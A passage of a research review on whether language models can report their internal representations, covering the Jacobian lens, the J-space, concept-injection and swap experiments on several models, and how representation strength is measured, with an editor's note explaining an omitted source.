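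According to the unexpected-event hypothesis, a model might describe a pattern by working it out again from the text. If it does, removing the feature behind the original behaviour would change the behaviour but not the description. Global workspace theory predicts that gradually strengthening a feature will suddenly change what the model can report, and Dehaene and Naccache mention early signs of such sudden changes in Claude's later layers.

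Some concepts from research on human learning have no clear equivalent in a transformer. Distinctiveness translates best, since researchers can measure the angle between the directions that represent two features. Strength is harder to measure. Counting active neurons isn't very informative when a feature is a direction spread across many of them, and a feature with a large activation may have little effect on later computation.

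Stability is even harder to apply to a transformer, because loops between brain regions keep a human representation active, whereas a transformer computes each token in a single forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers may partly stand in for time, and that writing successive tokens also creates a loop. But attention lets a model retrieve information from an earlier position, so a representation can be available later without staying active in between.

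In people, practice keeps changing the connections between neurons. A language model's weights change during training but normally stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever it learns from examples in a prompt exists only in its activations. A standard transformer also uses the same number of layers for every token, so it has no direct counterpart to the experience of responding unusually fast, which may prompt people to search for an explanation.

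### An illustration with two similar features

A toy example shows how the three properties could trade off. Suppose a model represents one of two concepts, each with its own unit-length direction, and the two directions have cosine similarity *c*. The model's state is the correct concept's direction multiplied by a strength *s*, plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. A reader averages the state over *n* positions with independent noise, takes the inner product of this average with each direction, and names the concept with the larger result.

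On average, the correct concept scores *s* and the other scores *sc*, a lead of *s*(1 − *c*). The noise in the difference between the scores has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − *c*)/*n*). Dividing the lead by this noise gives the chance of naming the wrong concept:

Φ(−(*s*/σ)√(*n*(1 − *c*)/2))

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives these error rates:

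| Strength *s* | Overlap *c* | Positions *n* | Chance of naming the wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 10% |

Doubling the strength helps exactly as much as averaging over four times as many positions. Either change nearly makes up for the overlap in this example. But if the two directions were identical, the reader would have to guess, no matter how strong or long-lasting the state was.

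Greater overlap makes it easier to notice that one of the two concepts is present. A reader could measure the state along the direction halfway between the two concepts' directions, where the signal is *s*√((1 + *c*)/2). This is 0.71*s* when the concepts' directions are perpendicular and 0.95*s* when *c* is 0.8.

The example assumes that the model has a suitable reader, which Cleeremans's second system has to learn. It also assumes that the noise at each position is independent. If attention copied the same noisy state from one position to the next, averaging would help much less.

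### Language models and artificial grammars

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, on three artificial-language tasks from human research. After each task, they asked the models about the patterns they had seen.

The first task produced something like the human gap between behaviour and description. The models read short passages with invented nouns, most of whose plurals ended in "-ka", and then supplied plurals for new nouns. When five of the nine training nouns took "-ka", GPT-4o used this ending 41.7% of the time. Yet in 15 runs, it never identified "-ka" as the regular ending, and it recognised that there was a regular pattern in only six. O3-mini used the ending 75.6% of the time and identified it in 10 of 15 runs.

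When only three of the nine nouns took "-ka", GPT-4o's use of it fell to 5.0%. O3-mini still used it 56.7% of the time and identified it in 7 of 15 runs. In this condition, runs that used "-ka" more also tended to recognise the pattern (*r* = 0.66).

In the second task, the models saw 24 sentences, each made of two phrases. Each phrase was a marker word followed by a content word, and each marker went with a particular set of content words. GPT-4o could explain the difference between markers and content words, but not which markers went with which content words. It could correct only the simpler kinds of error.

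O3-mini rejected almost every test sentence, including the grammatical ones. It often explained that it had compared them with the examples and treated any difference as a mistake. This explanation fits its behaviour. But when Ma and Xu asked it to correct ungrammatical sentences, it succeeded on nearly all of them by referring back to the examples. It had the information it needed to judge the sentences better, but had used a poor rule.

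The third task used letter strings, such as "X X V J", from two grammars. The models judged 120 strings and learned after each one whether they were right. Both improved over the six blocks of trials and did better on the simpler grammar, as people do. Afterward, they also answered more questions about the simpler grammar correctly, so they had more verbal knowledge of the grammar on which they performed better. The questions were open and the models had to answer in words, so this test measured what they could state, although Ma and Xu call it a test of implicit knowledge.

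These results are compatible with all of the human accounts. Ma and Xu didn't measure the models' activations, so we can't tell whether the patterns the models described were represented more strongly or distinctly. The models could also consult the examples again when answering questions, whereas people in a sequence-learning experiment have to rely on memory. A correct description might therefore come from a new search through the text, without access to the representation that guided the earlier answers.

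## Representations in a form the model can put into words

The toy example of two similar features assumed that the directions to compare were already known. In a transformer, the later layers have to read the representation, and they may turn some directions into words more easily than others. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding the directions that later layers do turn into words.

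### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a very small vector δ to the residual stream *h*(*t*) at a middle layer and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It can therefore shift the final-layer vector *H*(*t*′) at the same position or any later one. If δ is small enough, the shift is nearly proportional to it:

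change in *H*(*t*′) ≈ [∂*H*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)] δ

The term in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the middle vector changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, as Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, explain. One is the general effect that an internal state has on later output, and the other is the particular use that the current context makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues isolate the general effect by averaging:

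*J* = average of ∂*H*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

This gives one matrix per layer. They averaged over 1,000 prompts but found that ten work almost as well, as Nanda (2026) notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

To read an activation *h*, researchers multiply it by *J*, apply the model's usual final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and multiply by the unembedding matrix *W*:

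scores = *W* norm(*Jh*)

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that an activation like this tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

The same calculation gives each token its own direction, the J-lens vector *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the fixed part of the normalisation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show that the ranking of tokens depends only on the inner products ⟨*v*, *h*⟩. A J-lens vector is therefore a feature direction labelled with a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that a small push along *v* raises the token's score more, on average, than a push of the same size in any other direction.

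### What could be said and what is being said

A made-up example shows why the average matters. Suppose one direction represents Paris and raises the score for "Paris" by 1 in each of 100 contexts. Another direction makes later layers repeat the previous word. It raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in the one context where the previous word is "Paris" and doesn't change it in the other 99.

In that one context, the second direction seems more closely tied to "Paris". Averaged over all 100 contexts, its effect is 0.03, while the first direction's is still 1. Averaging mostly removes effects specific to what the model is saying in one context and keeps what it could say about Paris in many. For this reason, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method".

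Averaging can also hide a concept that the model could name when asked. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ordinary text also seldom includes questions about a model's internal state. A word's appearance in the J-lens is therefore evidence of a general tendency to say it, and researchers need separate experiments to find out whether the model can report the concept.

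### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which *J* is the identity matrix. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

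The usual explanation for this difference is the mismatch in coordinates between layers. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request, emphasises a different reason, which is that the J-lens includes effects on later positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" that are unlikely to be the next word but may be useful later, and the J-lens can pick these up. In the original paper's comparisons, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

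The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses both on Minerva-7B to look for tokens that the model represents but suppresses. In the layers where the J-lens is supposed to work best, it found such tokens on 25 prompts, and the logit lens found them on 21.

The tuned lens also uses a linear map for each layer, but researchers train the map to predict the model's final output. Nanda argues that such a map learns associations as well as contents. If a middle layer represents France and later layers usually go on to compute Paris, the trained map can learn to read "Paris" from the representation of France, skipping the intermediate step that researchers wanted to see. The Jacobian measures the effect of an increase in the representation of France that is too small to set off much further processing.

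### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole space. Some combination of them could then reproduce any activation. To make the idea of a verbalizable part useful, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many vectors they may combine. *J-Space* defines the J-space at a given layer as the set of points that a nonnegative combination of at most *k* J-lens vectors can produce, with *k* usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, which an algorithm finds approximately, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

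The limit *k* largely determines which points this definition includes. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, can produce every point in the plane when *k* = 2, but only three rays when *k* = 1. A vector halfway between two of those rays is 60° from each, so the nearest point on either ray has half the vector's length and accounts for a quarter of its squared length. The J-space is a much larger version of this arrangement. It isn't a separate region of the network, and adding two of its points can give a point outside it.

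The choice of 25 has some empirical basis. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Those vectors explained at most about 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

Several vectors can represent parts of the same thing, so 25 vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache cite a later analysis that found about six coherent ideas in total, with one or two at each layer.

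### Swapping one word for another

The simplest test of whether J-lens vectors affect reports is to swap one for another. In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then say which one it was. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before the model answered. When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "rugby" vector, the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

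The swap has to account for overlap between the two directions. Suppose the vectors for soccer and rugby have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the activation contains soccer at strength 3 and no rugby. Its inner products with the two vectors are 3 and 1.5, so using them as coordinates would wrongly count some rugby as present. Researchers instead solve for the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce the activation, which gives 3 and 0. They then swap these to 0 and 3 and leave everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged.

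Swaps can also change answers that depend on the concept without naming it. Replacing France with China can change the model's answer about the capital from Paris to Beijing and about the language from French to Chinese. Swaps often fail, however. In 192 such trials, an ordinary swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 76 times, and a swap of twice the strength did so 101 times.

In another experiment, the researchers used concept injection. They told Claude that they might have put a thought about a particular word into its activations, added a J-lens vector such as the one for "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the injected one in most trials. The injection mainly affected what Claude said when it was describing the thought, and didn't make it say the word at every opportunity.

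This timing matters because the J-lens selects directions that make words more likely, so those directions will have some connection with verbal reports by design. A vector that simply made the model say "lightning" would have done so at other points too. But the experiment doesn't fully address Lindsey's concern about a model that says "love" only because researchers have made that word likely. Once the model has begun to name a thought, a stored tendency to say "lightning" could supply the name even if the model doesn't represent the fact that the thought is there.

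### Splitting a concept into two parts

Even if J-lens vectors can drive reports, other directions for the same concepts might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting concept vectors into a J-space component and the rest. *J-Space* reports that the J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. At 6.5%, the rest of the vector is almost four times as long as the J-space component.

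In another of the commentaries, Butlin and colleagues, who study consciousness in AI, write that models usually named a concept when researchers injected its J-lens vector, but that the non-J-space components did not produce such reports, even though they made up the larger part. Similarly, in multi-step reasoning, the J-space component accounted for only around 10–15% of the variance in directions for intermediate concepts, but for most of their ability to change the answer.

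An independent test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, shows how large this effect can be and how much it depends on where researchers draw the boundary. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes vectors for concepts such as elephants, secrecy and loneliness. Each is the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average for 100 other words. The test then split each vector in two. It defined the J part as everything within the *r* directions to which the averaged Jacobian responds most strongly, instead of looking for a small set of word vectors.

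At *r* = 200, the J part held 6.1% of the variance, close to the figure for Claude. A first test with six concepts seemed to confirm the original finding, since the model was more likely to say it detected a thought when the J part was injected. With 16 concepts, the result reversed. The model named the concept about half the time when the remainder was injected and never when the J part was. The expected pattern returned only with larger values of *r*. At *r* = 2,000, the model named the concept in 80% of trials with the J part and never with the remainder.

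The 80% result is weaker support than it seems. The boundary was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new concepts. At that boundary, the J part also held about 30% of the variance. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, and 2,000 picked at random would hold about 24%, so this J part isn't a small, special portion of the concept. The reversal at *r* = 200 may simply mean that the Jacobian's strongest directions aren't the ones that carry a particular word. The sparse definition avoids this because it can choose different vectors for each concept.

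In the Llama experiment, both parts were rescaled to the length of the original vector before injection, so the J part had no advantage in length. Twelve further trials also bear directly on the role of size. In these, the injected vector combined the J part of one concept with the remainder of another, such as justice with loneliness. The model named a concept in only three of these trials, each time the one from the J part.

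Injecting the remainder while the model read neutral text still raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 units, making the word at least several hundred thousand times more likely. Yet the model didn't name the concept when asked about its thoughts, so a representation can make a word much more likely without enabling the model to report that representation. An increase this large probably involves effects that an average over tiny changes doesn't capture.

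Whether a model can report a representation depends on its format, not just its size. A model can name a short vector in the right format while failing to report a much longer one in the wrong format. This is a problem for any version of the strength account that measures strength by vector length or share of the variance. It is less of a problem if strength means the effect on the later computation that produces a report. Size can still matter once the format is right. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), researchers injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" more and more strongly into a model called Ouro-2.6B, and the word climbed steadily in the ranking of possible answers until the model could report it.

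### Repeating the experiments on other models

Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, leaving out the first four tokens because their vectors were unusually long. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. They also found the expected intermediate concepts when the model handled foreign-language prompts and misspelled words.

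The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed on Qwen, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. In questions that required two facts, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. If the model represents France and Paris in similar ways, changing France may partly change Paris directly, in which case the experiment wouldn't show that the model used France as a step. Nanda finds this explanation less likely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers.

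Nanda concludes that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. The replication is encouraging but not strong evidence on the narrower question of what a model can report, because the effect on reports was weak.

The J-lens did less well in an independent test on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. It was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In checks of the implementation, it reproduced the logit lens exactly when *J* was the identity, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out more of the early tokens improved the J-lens by up to 20 times, but the logit lens still did better.

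Much of this has little bearing on verbal reports. The logit lens is best suited to predicting the next word, and it works unusually well on GPT-2. The test didn't involve swaps, injections or unspoken intermediate steps, and GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions about itself. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its use of later positions should have helped there. The J-lens probably doesn't work on every transformer, so researchers should check it on each new model before relying on its results.

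### What the average leaves out

Why should an average of tiny effects tell us anything about a full-sized activation? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical answer. Let *f*(*h*) be the average final-layer vector that follows from an activation *h*. If activations have a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of *f* = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹

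The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of *f*(*h*) from *h*. Under this condition, averaging many local slopes gives the best straight-line approximation to the whole function.

The function *f*(*h*) = *h*³ illustrates the condition in one dimension. If *h* is a standard normal variable, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If *h* is always either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has slope 1.

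This result seems to conflict with Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens beats the tuned lens. If averaging Jacobians amounted to linear regression, the J-lens should pick up the same misleading associations as the tuned lens. There are at least two reasons why it might not. First, real activations aren't Gaussian, and Dehaene and Naccache note that activity in the J-space is especially "spiky". Second, the final vector depends on other positions as well as on *h*. Suppose two positions both carry a signal for "Paris", the signals always rise and fall together, and each adds 1 to the word's score. A regression on the first position alone would estimate its effect as 2, while the Jacobian holds the second position fixed and gives the correct answer, 1.

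In tests on Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the approximation's errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output, which would explain why early J-lens readings are often meaningless. They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. In practice, then, the J-lens depends heavily on what the model is about to say, even though it formally averages over everything the model might say later.

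Rebuilding the lens from only the strongest 20% of position pairs raised the average number of places where a relevant intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks. Keeping only the strongest 1% reduced it to 16.5. Much, but not all, of what the full average includes therefore seems to be noise.

The original J-lens can also miss concepts. *R-lens* describes a variant that changes how the derivatives are computed, for example by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, but leaves the model's output unchanged. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. So when the J-lens doesn't show a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent, or even that it is in a form the model can't put into words.

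### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts take more than one token to express. Gong and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", Llama 3.1 8B should first infer "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

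Concept Lens takes words from the J-lens as possible beginnings of phrases and has the model complete them. It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed prompt, extracts a representation of the phrase from the model's activations, and measures how well this matches the original activation. On 2,400 prompts and five open models, the right concept was in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. For a method that relies on a list of concepts prepared in advance, the figure was 21.7%.

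Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Swapping the representations of two phrases also moved the models' answers in the expected direction. Some concepts therefore look unverbalizable through the J-lens only because the vocabulary has no single token for them.

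The limitation varies with the language of the tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda's team found one meaning "what does this mean" in the J-lens when the model read ambiguous lines. Pushing the model's activations away from this and three similar tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. An English vocabulary might have no single token for the same internal state. Spacing can also matter. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is one token after a space and two without it. Huang and Wang avoid relying on a single token by reading and changing a concept through a set of related tokens, and found that larger sets generally gave stronger effects.

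Butlin and colleagues also suggest that the model's accessible concepts may not correspond one-to-one with the words in its vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may have separate J-lens vectors even if the model uses one representation for all three. The model may also have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, while the vocabulary has only "dog" for both. They also warn that J-lens vectors could be influential in many different ways and have nothing in common except the property used to select them. In that case, the evidence would support the existence of a set of reportable representations, but not of a single mechanism that makes them reportable.

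Some evidence suggests that the J-space poorly represents which thing fills which role. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether probes can recover this information from an activation's J-space component. Across a wide range of probe settings, accuracy reached at most 64.5%, compared with 67.8% to 72.4% for a random subspace of matched size. A model whose J-space contains "dog", "man" and "bite" may therefore store who bit whom mostly elsewhere. To report the event correctly, it would have to get that information into the sentence by a route that a list of J-lens words doesn't reveal.

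---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S7. According to the researcher's note, the tool marked that paper "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it under another address, and S7 is the same paper at another address. Everything in the section about Gurnee and colleagues' work comes from the other pages. The section therefore lacks the 59% against 5% swap result and the clamping control, which you asked for but only S7 contains. The report's first section also cites this paper, so you may want to check that passage too.

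## How strength is measured and how it affects reports

Whether strong representations are easier to report depends on how strength is measured, because a model can report a short vector that is in the right format and miss a much longer one. Researchers use at least five measures, which can rank the same two states differently.

### Five measures

Let *h* be the residual stream at one layer and position, and let *v* be a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows each measure for two invented three-dimensional states, with *v* = (1, 0, 0). The first state has length 5 and the second has length 13.

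| Measure | Formula | *h* = (3, 4, 0) | *h* = (4, 3, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ | 3 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity | ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ / ‖*h*‖ | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| SAE activation | max(0, ⟨*h*, *w*⟩ − *b*) | 1 | 2 |
| Relative size of an injection | α / ‖*h*‖ | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Effect of ablation | *y*(*h*) − *y*(*h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*) | 6.0 | 3.1 |

Projection is how far the state extends along the concept's direction, and cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the whole state. An SAE measures the state along a learned direction *w*, here the same as *v*, and outputs zero unless the result exceeds a threshold *b*, here 2. Relative injection size applies only to vectors that researchers add, and is the length of the added vector, here 5, divided by the length of the state (in practice, a typical length for that layer).

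Ablation removes the state's component along *v* and measures the change in some output *y*. In the example, *y* is a word's score, which the next layer computes by rescaling the state to length 1 and then multiplying its component along *v* by ten.

Projection and SAE activation are higher for the second state, but ablation has a larger effect on the first. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a concept can lose influence when the rest of the state grows, even if its projection hasn't changed.

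### When the measures disagree

An injection coefficient means little without the length of the state it changes. Rubin and colleagues measured a median state length of 2.464 at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where another team had injected a vector of length 5. The injected vector was therefore about 2.03 times the median state length.

Even injections of equal relative size can have very different effects. When Rubin and colleagues injected vectors four times the median length into OLMo 3 32B, the model correctly named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time for injections at the first layer and 37.7% of the time at layer 6. Success at layer 6 also depended on the kind of vector. It was 42.8% for vectors representing a concept and 32.6% for vectors pointing in a random direction.

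SAE activations have a different problem because each feature has its own normal range. *SAIF* (2025), which describes a method for steering how models follow instructions, therefore expresses each change as a number of standard deviations of the feature's usual activation. Steering worked in Gemma 2 models for changes of up to one standard deviation in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it worked only up to a tenth of a standard deviation, so this unit isn't comparable between models either.

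Cosine similarity can be high when a concept has little effect on what the model writes. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured the cosine similarity between its activations and an "aquariums" vector. The similarity rose well above that for unrelated words, especially at certain tokens. It also rose, though less, when the model was told not to think about aquariums. By the final layer the similarity had returned to its usual level, so the concept was present in the middle of the network but wasn't making the model more likely to say the word.

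Ablation is the most relevant measure for a theory of reporting, because a representation can cause a report only by affecting later computation. But if the model stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing. The result also depends on which output researchers measure, because a state can strongly affect behaviour while having almost no effect on reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a pain state that changes a model's behaviour and that researchers can still decode where the model forms its answer. None of the questions they tried made the model report this state more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

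### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can study the effect of strength most directly by setting it themselves. In the concept injection experiment, Lindsey computed a word's vector as described earlier, by taking the activation after "Tell me about" and the word and subtracting the average for 100 other words. This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves mostly what is particular to the word. Lindsey then added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. These numbers multiply the vector at its original length, so they aren't comparable with the coefficients in studies that first rescale the vector to length 1.

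The prompt told the model that it was talking to an interpretability researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition enforces Lindsey's internality criterion.

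Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Each setting had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to inflate the figure. But Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

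After weak injections, the model usually denied detecting anything, but the concept still influenced some of its denials. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The representation was strong enough to affect the model's choice of words but didn't produce a report, much as Cleeremans and Jiménez would predict for a representation of middling quality.

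When the injection was too strong, the concept affected the output more than in the successful trials, but the model no longer described it as a thought. With "dust", the model described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, as if it were a person. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

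Size alone rarely made an injection noticeable. Random vectors had no effect on detection until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed to detect 9 of 100. The model detected reversed concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones at strength 4, though the words it named for them had no clear pattern.

Detection also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had noticed the concept. The original prompt may have helped by telling the model what to look for.

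### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection could also produce a "yes" without being detected, by making the model more likely to agree with whatever it is asked. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They multiplied concept vectors of length 1 by a coefficient from 1 to 5 and added them to the tokens of a short sentence. Then they asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence.

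They compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" instead of reading its reply. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 points lower than "NO". They counted an injection as detected if it made this gap smaller. By that standard, the model detected 97.3% of injections at the first layer with a coefficient of 5, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They then repeated the injections but asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards "YES" was almost the same. At the first layer with a coefficient of 5, the shift was 3.19 points for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of 0.01 points.

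The apparent success rate is therefore not evidence of detection. Adjusting for the model's starting preference also makes the rate look more impressive than it was. The model initially favored "NO" by 3.96 points, and the injection shifted it only 3.19 points towards "YES", so on average it still preferred "NO" even at the setting with 97.3% accuracy. Injections at later layers shifted its answers slightly towards "NO", again by the same amount for both kinds of question.

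*Can LLMs Introspect?* gives further evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does poorly when asked directly. The model reported a hidden intervention on 35.8% of trials with an injection, but also on 32.9% of trials where only the prompt was manipulated. When "prompt manipulation" was also an option, the model chose it on 30.0% of the injected trials and "hidden intervention" on 28.9%.

The same bias doesn't explain the results for Opus 4.1. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The models differ in size and training, and the studies differ in injection location and scoring. We can't tell which of these differences matters, so a study of a new model needs its own control questions.

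### Locating and comparing injections

Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and told the model that one sentence contained an injected thought. They took the number with the highest score as the model's answer. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help the model pick the right sentence. They also tested each set of sentences ten times, with the injection in a different sentence each time, so that a preference for a particular number or sentence couldn't raise the average.

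The model chose the right sentence most often at layer 2 with a coefficient of 5, in 88% of trials, where chance is 10%. The best reported accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, with a coefficient of 8. From layer 11 onward, accuracy was no better than chance.

In their other test, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence. At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time when the coefficients were 3 and 7, and 73% of the time when they were 2 and 6. Chance is 50%, and accuracy averaged 47% across layers 15 to 30.

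These two pairs have the same difference, but 6 is three times 2, while 7 is only about 2.3 times 3. If the model judged strengths by their ratio, as people roughly do with weights and brightness, it should have done better on 2 and 6. One possible reason it didn't is that an injection with a coefficient of 2 is close to the weakest the model can detect. Two pairs are too few to establish this.

Attention may explain how the model solves both tasks. After an injection at layer 2, Hahami and colleagues measured how much attention the final position paid to each of five sentences. In all 32 attention heads of the next layer, attention to the altered sentence increased the most. The correct number emerged more slowly. The logit lens identified it with 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. Injections at late layers may fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal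 into an answer.

If this account is right, the model's answers faithfully report a narrow fact, as do those of the rule that responds to long vectors, and the model can produce them without identifying the concept.

Early layers work best here, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model. The tasks were different. Lindsey's model had to detect a concept and name it, and the injection continued while it replied. Llama had to carry information from one sentence to a later position and convert it into a number. The best layer for an injection therefore depends on the task and doesn't show where a model introspects.

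In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) extended both tests to six Llama and Gemma models. On abstract concepts, peak accuracy at comparing strengths rose from about 85% for the smallest Gemma model to about 95% for the largest. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, did no better than chance on either task. Training it on examples of its own altered activations raised its average accuracy at locating injections from 9.6% to 60.6%. The injections were no stronger after training, so weak injections can't have been the main reason it failed before.

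### Concepts injected at the same strength

Concepts injected at the same strength can have very different detection rates, which suggests that strength does not largely determine what a model reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, with a strength of 4. The model detected "Trees" on 97% of trials and "Monuments" on none. Overall, 242 of the 500 concepts had a detection rate of at least 32%.

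The vectors' lengths didn't explain the difference. Their projections onto a single direction, which separated the concepts the model usually detected from those it usually missed, accounted for about 31% of the variation in detection rates. Predictions from the whole concept vector accounted for 44%, and predictions from how thousands of features in later layers responded to the injection accounted for 62%.

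The direction that separated detected from undetected concepts also had a causal effect on detection. Macar and colleagues took vectors for concepts that the model usually detected and replaced their component along this direction with that of a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so both parts affected detection.

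Gemma never falsely claimed a detection on the standard prompt, so a constant tendency to say "yes" can't explain its successes. The injections themselves could still have pushed it towards "yes", as in Llama. If they did this along a single direction, a vector and its opposite shouldn't both trigger detection, because one would push towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested this with the differences between pairs of concepts. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference and its opposite both triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. In their account, the model says "no" by default, and large changes in many directions can switch that default off.

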